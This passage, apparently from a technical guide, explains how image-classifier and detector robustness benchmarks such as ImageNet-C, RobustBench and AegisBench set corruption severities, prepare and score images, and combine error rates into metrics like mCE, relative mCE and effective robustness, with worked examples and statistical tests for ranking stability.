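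Low light shows how a physical unit works. Photographers measure light in stops, and each stop is a halving. If a program multiplies the light by a gain $g$, the loss is

$$\text{stops lost}=-\log_2 g.$$

The table gives Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three levels. The last column shows how much shot noise grows relative to the signal. It is calculated from the gain $g$ as $1/\sqrt{g}$, because shot noise is proportional to the square root of the photon count.

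| Severity | Gain | Stops lost | Average brightness of the stored picture | Growth in relative shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.60 | 0.24 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.94 | 0.15 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 0.045 | 4.47 | 0.12 | 4.7 times |

At severity 3 the camera receives 4.5% of the original light, a loss of about 4.5 stops. Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe this as a dim dusk exposure, not darkness.

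The gain has to apply to the light, not to the pixel values in the file. Image files store each value as roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so the AegisBench program converts the values to light, applies the gain, adds noise, and converts the result back. With a gain of 0.045, a mid-grey pixel stored as 0.5 falls to about 0.12 before the noise. Multiplying the stored values by 0.045 instead would remove almost ten stops of light and make the "dusk" setting close to night.

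Haze can also be measured physically, by its optical depth, the exponent $\beta d$ in the haze formula. AegisBench's three smoke levels have optical depths of 0.36, 0.80 and 1.39, so on average 70%, 45% and 25% of the object's own light gets through. With $\beta$ at 0.02 per metre, the strongest level corresponds to an object about 70 metres away. ImageNet-C's fog also lets through 25% at severity 5, so by this measure it equals AegisBench's severity 3.

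Two corruptions can have equal measurements and still differ in difficulty. Smoke and dust at severity 3 leave almost the same contrast in the AegisBench pictures, 0.0475 and 0.0489. Yet on one of the two picture collections, a detector called YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. The simulated dust is brown and grainy as well as pale, and contrast does not measure color or grain.

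The effect of a given severity also depends on the size of the object. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale blur to the width of the frame, so their strongest motion blur is 100 pixels long on a 4,000-pixel frame and 16 pixels long on a 640-pixel one. In both collections, most people occupy a box with the same area as a square 32 to 96 pixels wide. At the same severity, the blur is therefore longer than most people's width in the large frames but shorter in the small ones.

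### Levels tied to what people can recognise

Severity measured in stops does not show whether a person could still recognise the object. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the severity limit by experiment. Its rule is that if a distortion does not change people's answers, it should not change the machine's either.

They first needed one scale for different distortions. They took an existing measure of picture quality, visual information fidelity (VIF), which was designed to match human opinion, and defined visual change as

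$$\Delta_v = 1-\mathrm{VIF}.$$

They set $\Delta_v$ to 0 if the distortion is invisible or improves the picture, so the scale runs from 0 to 1.

About 2,000 people then looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and judged whether each one showed a car. For each of eight distortions, Hu and colleagues collected five answers on each of 1,000 distorted pictures, and as many on the undistorted originals. They sorted the distorted pictures by visual change and looked for the point where people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. This happened at a visual change of 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.94 for JPEG compression, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.84 for frost and 0.77 for contrast.

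ImageNet-C matches these limits poorly. Its range is too narrow for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, because people could still recognise cars in pictures more damaged than the suite's. For brightness, the range extends past the human limit.

The range of severity tested can change how models rank. Hu and colleagues also tested seven networks on the car task with CIFAR-10-C, the counterpart of ImageNet-C for 32-by-32-pixel images. Under JPEG compression, a network trained against small adversarial changes came first with 99.1%, ahead of one trained with Gaussian noise at 99.0%. But CIFAR-10-C doesn't cover the full range of JPEG compression that people tolerate. Over that full range, the adversarially trained network fell to fifth place with 94.4%, and the noise-trained one came first with 97.0%.

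These limits hold only for the task and pictures used to measure them. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet pictures but 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. The task matters too, because spotting a car is far easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Noise that leaves a car recognisable may well hide the difference between two terriers. A suite therefore needs human data for its own task. LAION-C, a newer suite, was calibrated with human observers.

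### Levels that cannot separate models

A condition helps rank models only if their error rates under it differ. In Hu and colleagues' car task, six ImageNet models scored between 99.50% and 99.72% under ImageNet-C's brightness corruption, so the best and worst differed by only about two pictures in every thousand. At the other extreme, all three detectors in AegisBench detected no people at the strongest low-light level.

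Conditions that every model passes or fails add the same amount to every model's average error, so they do not reverse the ranking, but they reduce the influence of the corruption they belong to. If every model fails completely at fog severities 4 and 5, only the other three fog levels separate the models, and fog affects the ranking less than a corruption with five useful levels.

Builders can avoid much of this by testing the severity levels on one weak and one strong model before finalizing them. The levels will still need revision as models improve. Conditions that every model fails are useless for ranking but still belong in the published profile, because buyers need to know that none of the models works in them.

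### When the distortion destroys the answer

Sometimes every model fails because the object is no longer visible. The label still describes the undamaged image, so the test marks a model wrong for not guessing it. A correct answer is also weak evidence of robustness, since the model may have inferred it from the background.

For this reason, *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) left out severity 5 of ImageNet-C, where they found that the damage often hides the object. They relied on their own judgement of the pictures, and they were studying methods for editing a vision model's internal representations, not ranking robust classifiers. Their decision is a reasonable precaution but weak evidence that severity 5 is unusable in general.

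Hu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for noise, blur and frost, at least for the easy question of whether a picture shows a car. Whether the label still fits a distorted picture probably depends on the corruption and the task, which would make the two positions compatible. If so, dropping level 5 for all 15 corruptions is too blunt, because it would remove usable blurred pictures along with unusable ones. Scores from the remaining 60 conditions would also no longer be comparable with published ones.

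A more careful approach is to show people a sample of pictures at every level and have them do the suite's own task. Their accuracy at each level has to be compared with their accuracy on clean pictures, because many people cannot tell dog breeds apart even in a perfect photograph. The builders can then remove the particular conditions in which people fail, and publish the ranking with and without those conditions.

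### Collecting the models

With the conditions settled, the testers collect trained models and record how their developers trained them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard with these records. It mostly covers deliberate attacks, but it also ranks models on common corruptions. To be listed, developers must publish a paper and share the trained network, and Croce and colleagues run the standard evaluation themselves. With the original developers' permission, they also put many of the networks into a shared library, the Model Zoo, where testers can load any of them with two lines of code. Later testers then don't have to rebuild each group's setup, where small differences in architecture or in the scaling of pixel values can cause mistakes.

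Recording each model's training data matters because two models may differ in their data as well as their training method. RobustBench marks every entry that used extra data. Croce and colleagues consider such data a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy.

Testers also need to know about augmentation, which means adding altered copies of pictures to the training set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state whether they trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions, and discourage them from doing so. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, in which all values within a range are equally likely. But uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise, and ImageNet-C's three types of noise overlap strongly, so training on uniform noise would probably help with all three. A developer can therefore follow the rule and still gain an advantage on a fifth of the suite.

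### Preparing the pictures

Many ImageNet classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. A common way to prepare a photograph is to shrink it until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224-by-224 square. Other models take larger pictures, and testers have to decide whether to allow this.

Croce and colleagues allow models to differ in resolution and input preparation, which they treat as part of a model's design, like its architecture. This is useful to a buyer, who will deploy the model together with its preparation code. But for a researcher comparing training methods, higher resolution may explain part of the difference between models, so such a comparison should use the same architecture and resolution throughout.

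Errors in preparing test pictures can change a ranking even when every model gets the same pictures. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues corrected a mistake in how RobustBench ran ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C pictures are already 224 pixels wide, but the code enlarged them to 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224. This discarded the outer 23% of every picture. Enlarging a picture also blends neighbouring pixels, which softens fine noise. The correction swapped the top two models on the leaderboard.

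Testers must also choose whether to apply the corruption before or after resizing. If software shrinks images from 2,240 pixels wide to 224 by averaging, each final pixel is the average of 100 original ones, which reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of 10. Gaussian noise added at severity 5 before shrinking therefore falls from a standard deviation of 0.38 to about 0.04, about half the value at severity 1. Shrinking likewise reduces a blur's radius from 10 pixels to one.

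A test of a deployed system should corrupt images before resizing them, because real noise and blur arise in the full-size picture. The severities then have to suit the camera's resolution. Corrupting images after resizing makes a given severity equally strong for every photograph, which is convenient for a general ranking. Vinaykumar and Kamasani corrupt theirs before resizing because their software cuts large drone pictures into as many as 20 overlapping tiles, and haze added tile by tile would not match at the edges.

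ImageNet-C's images are stored as JPEGs, so a model that handles compression badly scores a little worse on all 15 corruptions, not just the JPEG one. A team that generates the corruptions itself and passes them straight to the model avoids this extra compression. The effect of light compression is probably small, but two models with close scores should run on the same files.

### Making the run repeatable

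Many corruptions are partly random, so if each model were tested on a different random draw, part of the difference in their scores would be due to chance. ImageNet-C avoids this by distributing images with the corruptions already applied.

A suite that generates its pictures on demand needs a fixed seed, a number that determines the sequence of random values. If the whole run uses one seed, changing the order of the pictures would give each of them different noise. Vinaykumar and Kamasani instead compute a separate seed from the picture's name, the corruption, the severity and one global number. Anyone with the original pictures can then recreate exactly the same test set on another machine, processing the pictures in any order.

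Software versions can also affect scores. Croce and colleagues found that the same model's clean accuracy varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of their 5,000 test pictures, between versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and its companion torchvision. They suspected small differences in the resizing code and kept the version numbers fixed. They did not expect such differences to affect the overall ranking, which is reasonable for models whose scores are far apart, but eight pictures could change the order of models with nearly equal scores.

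### One scoring rule and one threshold

Scoring a classifier is simple because its top label is either right or wrong. For a detector, testers need a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the true one. Vinaykumar and Kamasani count a person as found if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. They allow one prediction per person and convert the output of all three detectors to one format before scoring. If each detector's own software computed its score, differences between the scoring rules could look like differences in robustness.

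Detectors also need a confidence threshold. A detector gives each possible person a score, and the deployed system reports only those above the threshold, which is its operating point. A lower threshold finds more people but raises more false alarms. Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose the threshold with the best F1 score on clean pictures kept apart from the test set, then keep it fixed for all the corrupted pictures. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of people found and the share of reports that are correct.

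A hypothetical example shows why the threshold should be frozen. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a hiker a score of 0.6 in clear air and 0.4 in fog, so it misses the hiker in fog. A tester who lowered the threshold to 0.3 for the foggy pictures would count the hiker as found, but a search team would have no labelled pictures of that day's fog to help them choose 0.3.

A frozen threshold can also make a model look worse than it is. If fog lowers all scores by the same amount, the detector still separates people from rocks, and a new threshold would restore much of its performance. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also report mean average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds. A model that does badly at the frozen threshold but well on this measure needs its scores recalibrated, while one that does badly on both can no longer separate people from the background.

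Some deployed systems adjust their thresholds automatically as conditions change. Testers should freeze the adjustment rule in these systems and let the threshold move. An ordinary classifier needs no threshold if it must always give a label, but it does need one if it can decline to answer and pass the picture to a person.

### What a full run costs

ImageNet's standard test pictures number 50,000. A full run of ImageNet-C therefore needs

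$$50{,}000\times 75 = 3.75\ \text{million predictions per model},$$

and 200 models need 750 million. The clean pictures add another 10 million. On a processor that handles 1,000 pictures per second, one model takes about an hour and 200 models take almost nine days. At 50 pictures per second, a plausible speed for a very large model, a single model takes 21 hours.

Storage is a smaller problem. Without compression, the 3.75 million pictures would fill about 560 gigabytes, which is a practical reason to use JPEG files despite the damage they add. The predictions from a full run take only 7.5 megabytes at two bytes per label, so testers have no good reason to keep only the error rates. With the individual predictions, others can recompute the scores under different weights or find which pictures two models disagree on.

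The most effective way to reduce computation is to use fewer pictures. Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 of the 50,000 at random, published the list, and use the same ones for every model and all 75 conditions, since otherwise one model might get an easier selection. This cuts the work to 375,000 predictions per model, or 75 million for 200 models. At 1,000 pictures per second, the whole comparison takes 21 hours instead of nearly nine days. The smaller sample increases the sampling error, and with only about five pictures per class, the results for single classes are almost useless.

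Testers can also cut the work by 40% by using three severity levels instead of five, but they then see less precisely where each model starts to fail, and their scores are no longer comparable with published ones.

If only the top of the ranking matters, a team can run all 200 models on the 5,000 pictures, then run only the best ten on the full set. The first stage takes 75 million predictions and the second takes 37.5 million, together 15% of the number needed to run every model on the full set. The number of models in the second stage should depend on how close the scores are around the cut-off, so that a small sampling error does not exclude the best model.

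## From error rates to a score

Several formulas can reduce a robustness profile to one number, and they can rank the same models differently. This invented example has a baseline model, three candidates and two conditions, so readers can check it by hand. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Clean error | Noise | Fog | Mean corrupted error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
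| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 100% | 100% |
| A | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 60.0% | 84% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 66.0% | 38% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.415 | 63.9% | 123% |

C has the lowest mean corrupted error, A has the lowest mean corruption error (mCE), and B has the lowest relative mCE.

### Mean corrupted error

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. For a suite with $|C|$ corruptions at five severities, the mean corrupted error is

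$$\bar{E}^f=\frac{1}{5\,|C|}\sum_{c}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f.$$

The mean error is the share of pictures that the model gets wrong if every condition is equally common. The example has only one severity, so C's mean is (0.43 + 0.40)/2 = 0.415. C's error is 11 percentage points lower than A's in noise and 10 points higher in fog, so its mean is half a point lower.

A mean error is easy to interpret because it doesn't depend on any other model, but the corruptions on which models differ most dominate the ranking. In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) tested nine networks on handwritten Tamil characters under ten corruptions. Accuracy under Gaussian noise, averaged over five severities, ranged from 0.8% to 97.3%. Accuracy under stroke thinning ranged only from 93.6% to 97.0%. A network's result on thin strokes therefore hardly affects its rank by mean error, even though thin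 strokes may matter a great deal to someone digitising old letters.

### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich made easy and hard corruptions more comparable by dividing each model's errors by those of AlexNet. Let $\bar{E}_c$ be a model's error on corruption $c$, averaged over the severities. The corruption error, and its average over all the corruptions, are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\bar{E}_c^f}{\bar{E}_c^{\text{baseline}}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_c \mathrm{CE}_c^f.$$

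The mCE is the ratio of a model's errors to the baseline's, averaged over the corruptions. A makes 60% as many errors as the baseline in both noise (0.54/0.90) and fog (0.30/0.50), so its mCE is 60.0%. C's ratios are 0.478 in noise and 0.80 in fog, which average to 63.9%.

A now ranks above C because dividing by the baseline's error amounts to applying a weight $w_c$:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_c w_c\,\bar{E}_c^f,\qquad w_c=\frac{1}{\bar{E}_c^{\text{baseline}}}.$$

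In the example, the weight is 1/0.90 = 1.11 for noise and 1/0.50 = 2 for fog, so a point of error in fog counts 1.8 times as much as a point in noise. C's 11-point advantage in noise becomes 12.2 weighted points, and its 10-point disadvantage in fog becomes 20. The weights depend on the baseline's error rates, not on how often cameras are used in fog.

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which predicts mCE from a network's weights, notes that a shared baseline does not change the order of models on any single corruption. That is correct, but averaging across corruptions can still change the order, as it does for A and C.

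The hidden weights on ImageNet-C differ moderately. According to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), AlexNet's error ranges from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise. A point of error on brightness therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. The three noise corruptions together have 17% of the total weight, compared with 20% in a plain average.

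The effect is larger when the baseline is very good at some corruptions and bad at others. Preethi and colleagues used VGG16-BN as their baseline. Their published accuracies imply a mean corrupted error of 40.0% for VGG16-BN and 37.4% for SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, yet SqueezeNet has the worse mCE, 1.10 against 1.00. Under stroke thinning, SqueezeNet's error is 6.4% and the baseline's is 4.2%, so a difference of only 2.2 points gives a ratio of 1.52. Under Gaussian blur, SqueezeNet's error is 21 points lower than the baseline's, but the ratio only falls to 0.73. Two stronger networks, EfficientNet and Swin, also rank differently on the two measures. EfficientNet has the lower mean error, 31.5% against 32.5%, but Swin has the lower mCE, 0.83 against 0.91.

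Ratios also have no upper limit. Under Gaussian noise, the network MnasNet makes about seven times as many errors as VGG16-BN, so this one corruption out of ten contributes about 0.7 of MnasNet's mCE of 1.85.

### Choosing the baseline

Any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale, but the choice of baseline can change the ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. An always-wrong baseline gives every corruption the same weight, so mCE becomes the mean corrupted error, which *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses. In the example, an always-wrong baseline would rank C first, as would any other baseline whose noise error is less than 1.1 times its fog error.

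A model can even gain from being the baseline. When A is the baseline, A scores 100% and C scores 106.5%, but when C is the baseline, C scores 100% and A scores 100.3%. This happens because an average of ratios gives more weight to increases than to equal proportional decreases. A model with half the baseline's error on one corruption and twice its error on another scores (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, which looks worse than the baseline.

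A geometric mean, the $|C|$-th root of the product of the $|C|$ ratios, avoids this problem because the baseline's errors cancel when two models are compared. In the example, it puts A ahead of C whatever the baseline. However, a single error rate of zero makes the whole score zero.

Baselines vary widely between suites. *From Code to Field* (2025), a study of mango-leaf diseases, uses ResNet101, and *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (2026) uses a convolutional network of its own. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a suite for models that answer questions about pictures, uses the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each of its two question sets. A weak baseline helps avoid very small denominators, but the two sets have different baselines, with clean errors of 14.7% and 68.8%, so the same mCE can correspond to very different error rates.

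The same problem affects comparisons between suites. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% on ImageNet-C, and ConvNeXt, a newer network, has almost the same mCE, 75%, on the Tamil characters. But their mean error rates on corrupted images are about 61% for ResNet-50 and 31% for ConvNeXt.

### Relative mCE

A model that makes half as many errors as the baseline on every kind of picture, including clean ones, has an mCE of 50%. It may simply be a better classifier, with no special ability to cope with noise or fog. To separate resilience from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error before dividing:

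$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\bar{E}_c^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f}{\bar{E}_c^{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The relative mCE is the average of these values over the corruptions. It measures how much the corruptions raise a model's error compared with how much they raise the baseline's. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0%, so by this measure corruption raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's, even though its mCE is much lower.

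In the example, noise raises the baseline's error by 0.50 and fog raises it by 0.10. B's error rises by 0.33 in noise and 0.01 in fog, which gives ratios of 0.66 and 0.10 and a relative mCE of 38%. A's error rises by 0.34 and 0.10, which gives ratios of 0.68 and 1.00 and a relative mCE of 84%. B scores much better on this measure even though A has the lower error on clean pictures, in noise and in fog.

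B has the better relative mCE largely because its clean error is already 0.30, which leaves it fewer correct answers to lose than A has. A classifier that guesses at random gets a perfect relative mCE of zero and a perfect retention ratio. A buyer choosing between the two finished models should take A.

The relative score is still useful to researchers. Fog barely affects B. If B's developers could lower its clean error to 0.20 and fog still added only 0.01, its error in fog would be 0.21, well below A's 0.30. The score can therefore help identify a training method or network design worth improving. It can't show that the improvement is possible, because the change that lowers the clean error may also make the model more sensitive to fog.

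Subtracting the clean error also makes the hidden weights more uneven. On ImageNet-C, brightness raises AlexNet's error by 13 points and impulse noise raises it by 49, so a one-point rise in a model's error under brightness counts nearly four times as much as one under impulse noise. In the example, if the baseline's error in fog were 0.45 instead of 0.50, the fog denominator would halve and C's relative mCE would jump from 123% to 223% with no change in C. If fog did not raise the baseline's error, the denominator would be zero and the score would be undefined.

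A relative score can be hard to interpret alone. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) tested a classifier that compares the activity of an untrained random network with a stored template for each digit. On corrupted handwritten digits, the classifier had a relative mCE of 34.1%, against 99.9% for ResNet-18. Its clean error was 11.7%, against 0.9% for ResNet-18, a drawback that Zhang acknowledges. Gaussian noise raised the classifier's error by 10% as much as it raised AlexNet's, and ResNet-18's by 56% as much. The classifier therefore made fewer errors than ResNet-18 under that noise only if AlexNet's error rose by more than about 23 percentage points, which a reader can't tell from the relative scores.

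However, a model can get a good relative score without having a high clean error. A simple network in the same comparison had a clean error of 1.9%, slightly below AlexNet's 2.1%, and a relative mCE of 52.1%. Its error started near AlexNet's and rose much less under corruption, so it was in fact more robust than AlexNet.

### One name, several formulas

Papers that report an "mCE" do not all calculate the same quantity. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses the name for the mean error, with no baseline. When there is a baseline, the severities can be combined in two ways. Preethi and colleagues follow Hendrycks and Dietterich in summing the errors over the severities and then dividing the model's total by the baseline's (a ratio of sums), which gives the same result as dividing the averages. A suite can also divide at each severity and then average the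 results (a mean of ratios).

Suppose the baseline's error is 0.40 in light fog and 0.60 in thick fog. Model D has errors of 0.20 and 0.56, and model E has errors of 0.30 and 0.45. E is ahead on the ratio of sums, with 0.75 to D's 0.76, but D is ahead on the mean of ratios, with 0.72 to E's 0.75. Dividing at each severity gives extra weight to the mild levels, where the baseline makes fewer errors.

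The choice also matters across corruptions. If a suite summed the errors over every corruption and divided only once, it would rank models exactly as mean corrupted error does. In the main example, C would score 59.3% and A 60.0%.

Papers also define "relative" scores differently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* subtracts the clean error without dividing by a baseline. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of microscope images of tissue, divides a model's mean corrupted error by its own clean error. Both formulas rank the example models B, C, A, while Hendrycks and Dietterich's ranks them B, A, C. *VLM-RobustBench* measures the loss relative to how much the picture contributes to a model's accuracy, because vision-language models can answer some questions from the text alone.

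### Flip rate

Error rates don't show whether a model's answers are steady. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure steadiness with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C. It has ten kinds of small change, such as a slight tilt or a little snow, and turns each test picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability under change $p$ is

$$\mathrm{FP}_p^f=\frac{\text{number of label changes between adjacent frames}}{m(n-1)}.$$

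Each sequence has $n-1$ pairs of adjacent frames, so the denominator is the total number of comparisons. For noise, the formula compares each frame with the clean first frame, because the random noise in one frame is unrelated to the noise in the next. When a picture gradually changed in size, ResNet-18 changed its answer between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time. The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten types of change.

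Error rates can't show how often a model changes its answer between nearly identical frames. Model A's error rate in fog is 30%. If it has that error rate on each of two nearly identical foggy frames, it could change its answer on anywhere from 0 to 60% of pictures. The share is 0 if A gives the same wrong answers both times, and 60% if it gets entirely different pictures wrong.

The flip rate has the opposite limitation, because it ignores the correct label. A model that gives every picture the same label gets a perfect score. A lasting mistake can also add very little to the flip rate. If a model switches from the right label to a wrong one halfway through a 31-frame sequence and stays there, it has flipped in only one of 30 comparisons. The measure is useful for video, where a flickering label can disrupt the system that receives it, but it should be reported with an error rate.

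### Worst-condition error

An average can hide a complete failure in one condition. The worst-condition error is the highest error anywhere in the profile:

$$E_{\max}^f=\max_{c,s}E_{s,c}^f.$$

In the example, the maximum is 0.43 for C, 0.54 for A and 0.63 for B, so C ranks first. The maximum covers only the conditions the suite lists, so it is not a worst case in the adversarial sense.

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues use a maximum for this reason in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026). They tested models that forecast sensor readings from past ones, and simulated eight types of fault in the data, such as drift, noise and missing values. For each fault, they divide a model's mean squared error by its error on clean data, and they rank models by the largest of the eight ratios. They average over severity first, so the score describes the worst type of fault rather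 than the worst single condition.

Their results include a real case like that of models A and B. On data from an electricity transformer, GRU, a recurrent network, had the best worst-fault ratio, 1.064, against 1.251 for DLinear, a linear model. But DLinear's squared error was lower both on clean data (0.438 against 0.664) and under its worst fault (0.548 against 0.707). Windmann and colleagues publish all three quantities for every model, so readers can see that GRU's good ratio comes with less accurate forecasts.

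A model's maximum error depends heavily on the hardest corruption in the suite. Impulse noise has the highest average error for seven of the nine networks in the Tamil suite, so ranking by worst corruption would mostly mean ranking by error on impulse noise. If every model fails completely in one condition, the maximum can't separate them. Adding conditions can't lower the maximum, so the same model tends to look worse on a long suite than on a short one.

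### Effective robustness

Relative mCE compares a model's rise in error with that of a single baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead compare each model with the general trend among ordinary models. More accurate classifiers usually do better on unfamiliar data too, so the aim is to find models that do better than their clean accuracy predicts. The effective robustness of model $f$ is

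$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted data. The function $\beta$ is a curve fitted to models that had no special training for robustness. Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy $a$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and then fit a straight line. The conversion keeps every prediction between 0 and 1 and accounts for a gain from 98% to 99% being harder than one from 50% to 51%.

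For the three example models, let $\mathrm{acc}_2$ be the mean accuracy over noise and fog. Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 1 and divides the odds of a correct answer by 3.5. A clean accuracy of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 3.5 gives odds of 1.14 to 1, or a predicted accuracy of 0.533. A clean accuracy of 0.70 gives a predicted accuracy of 0.40.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Predicted accuracy under corruption | Actual | Effective robustness |
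|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.580 | +0.047 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.530 | +0.130 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.585 | +0.052 |

B comes first again because it is 13 points more accurate under corruption than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. Low clean accuracy alone does not raise the score here, since an ordinary weak model lies on the curve and scores zero.

Effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. If a training method turned A into B, effective robustness would increase from 0.047 to 0.130, but accuracy would fall on both clean and corrupted pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, $\tau=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the model with the method and $f$ the one without it. Here $\tau$ is 0.53 − 0.58 = −0.05, so the method lowered accuracy on corrupted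 pictures. They count a method as useful only if both $\rho$ and $\tau$ are positive.

The fitted curve replaces the baseline and has similar problems. Fitting it requires many ordinary models, and the result depends on which ones the testers include. The curve is also unreliable for a new model whose clean accuracy is far above that of every model in the fit. Taori and colleagues warn that, on other kinds of shifted data, the trend may have a different shape or depend on a model's architecture.

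### What to ask for beside a score

A reader given a single robustness score also needs the model's clean error, the name of the baseline and the baseline's error on each corruption. With the baseline's errors, the reader can undo the division and recover the model's actual error rates. Publishing a second score also helps. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the mean corrupted error next to the mCE, so readers can see whether the AlexNet weights affect the models' ranking. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* trains its models on random pixel noise, so it also reports the mean error without the suite's four noise corruptions, in case the training helps only with noise.

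The full profile is the most useful thing to ask for, because a buyer can then apply weights that fit the intended use. In the example, A beats B under any weights, but the choice between A and C depends on the mix of distortions. If the bad pictures are all caused by fog or noise, A makes fewer errors than C when fog accounts for more than about 52% of them, and otherwise C does.

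## How stable a ranking is

Even with the same score formula, using different test images, retraining the models, or choosing different test conditions can change the ranking. A larger test set reduces only the uncertainty from the choice of images.

### The choice of test images

A test set is a sample of the photographs that its builders could have collected, and another sample would give slightly different error rates. For a model with error rate $p$ on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

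$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an error rate of 40%, the margin is 0.4 percentage points on 50,000 images, 1.4 points on the 5,000 that RobustBench uses, and 3 points on 1,000. Suppose one model has an error rate of 40% in fog and another has 41%, each on 5,000 images. If the testers had used different images for each model, the margin on the difference would be $\sqrt2$ times as wide as for one model, or 1.9 points, and a one-point gap would be weak evidence that the first model is better.

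A suite runs every model on the same images, which makes the comparison much sharper. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on the difference between their error rates. Only the images on which exactly one of them fails matter. If one model alone fails on $b$ images and the other alone fails on $c$, the difference in error is $(b-c)/n$, and its 95% margin is about

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

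Suppose the weaker model fails on 175 foggy images that the better one gets right, and the better one fails on 125 that the weaker one gets right. The margin of error is then 0.7 points, so the one-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the counts were 525 and 475, the gap would still be one point, but the margin would be 1.2 points. Pairing therefore helps most when the two models tend to fail on the same images.

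McNemar's test uses the same counts to calculate how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if the two models were equally good. In that case, either model would be equally likely to be the one that fails on an image where only one does. A split at least as uneven as 175 to 125 would occur by chance about once in 200 tries, and one at least as uneven as 525 to 475 about once in eight.

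Thapa and Karki (2026), in *Barnamala*, applied this test to handwritten Devanagari characters. The four best networks in their comparison have accuracies between 99.68% and 99.74%, a difference of about eight of the 13,800 test images. The best trained copy of their own network, Barnamala, made 34 errors, and the 95% interval for its accuracy is 99.66% to 99.82%, which includes the published accuracies of the other three. They also compared Barnamala with MallaNet, a network about 16 times its size, which made 40 errors. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.345, so there is no good evidence that either network is better on clean characters.

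A robustness score combines results from many conditions, and the baseline errors used in mCE also depend on which images are tested. Testers can estimate a score's uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw 50,000 images at random from the test set's 50,000, with replacement, so some images repeat and others are left out. They then recompute the baseline's errors and every model's score on that draw. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of a model's scores gives its confidence interval.

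Each draw has to pick whole images and keep their results for all 75 conditions, because the 3.75 million predictions in a full ImageNet-C run come from only 50,000 photographs. A fire engine half hidden behind a tree is hard to recognise in fog, noise and blur alike, so its 75 results are correlated. If testers treated every prediction as independent, the margin at an error of 0.40 would be only 0.05 percentage points. If any two results for the same image instead have a correlation $r$ of 0.4, the variance is $(1+74r)/75$ times that of a single condition, and the margin is 0.27 points, more than five times as wide.

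Resampling conditions would instead estimate how much the score might change with another list of corruptions. It would also treat the 75 conditions as a random sample, although the builders picked the corruptions by hand and gave each one five severities. If images also come in groups, such as hundreds of frames from each of a few drone flights, testers should resample whole groups.

A leaderboard of 200 models has 19,900 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would still produce about 1,000 false differences. For long leaderboards, testers should use a stricter level or a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

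### Training the same model again

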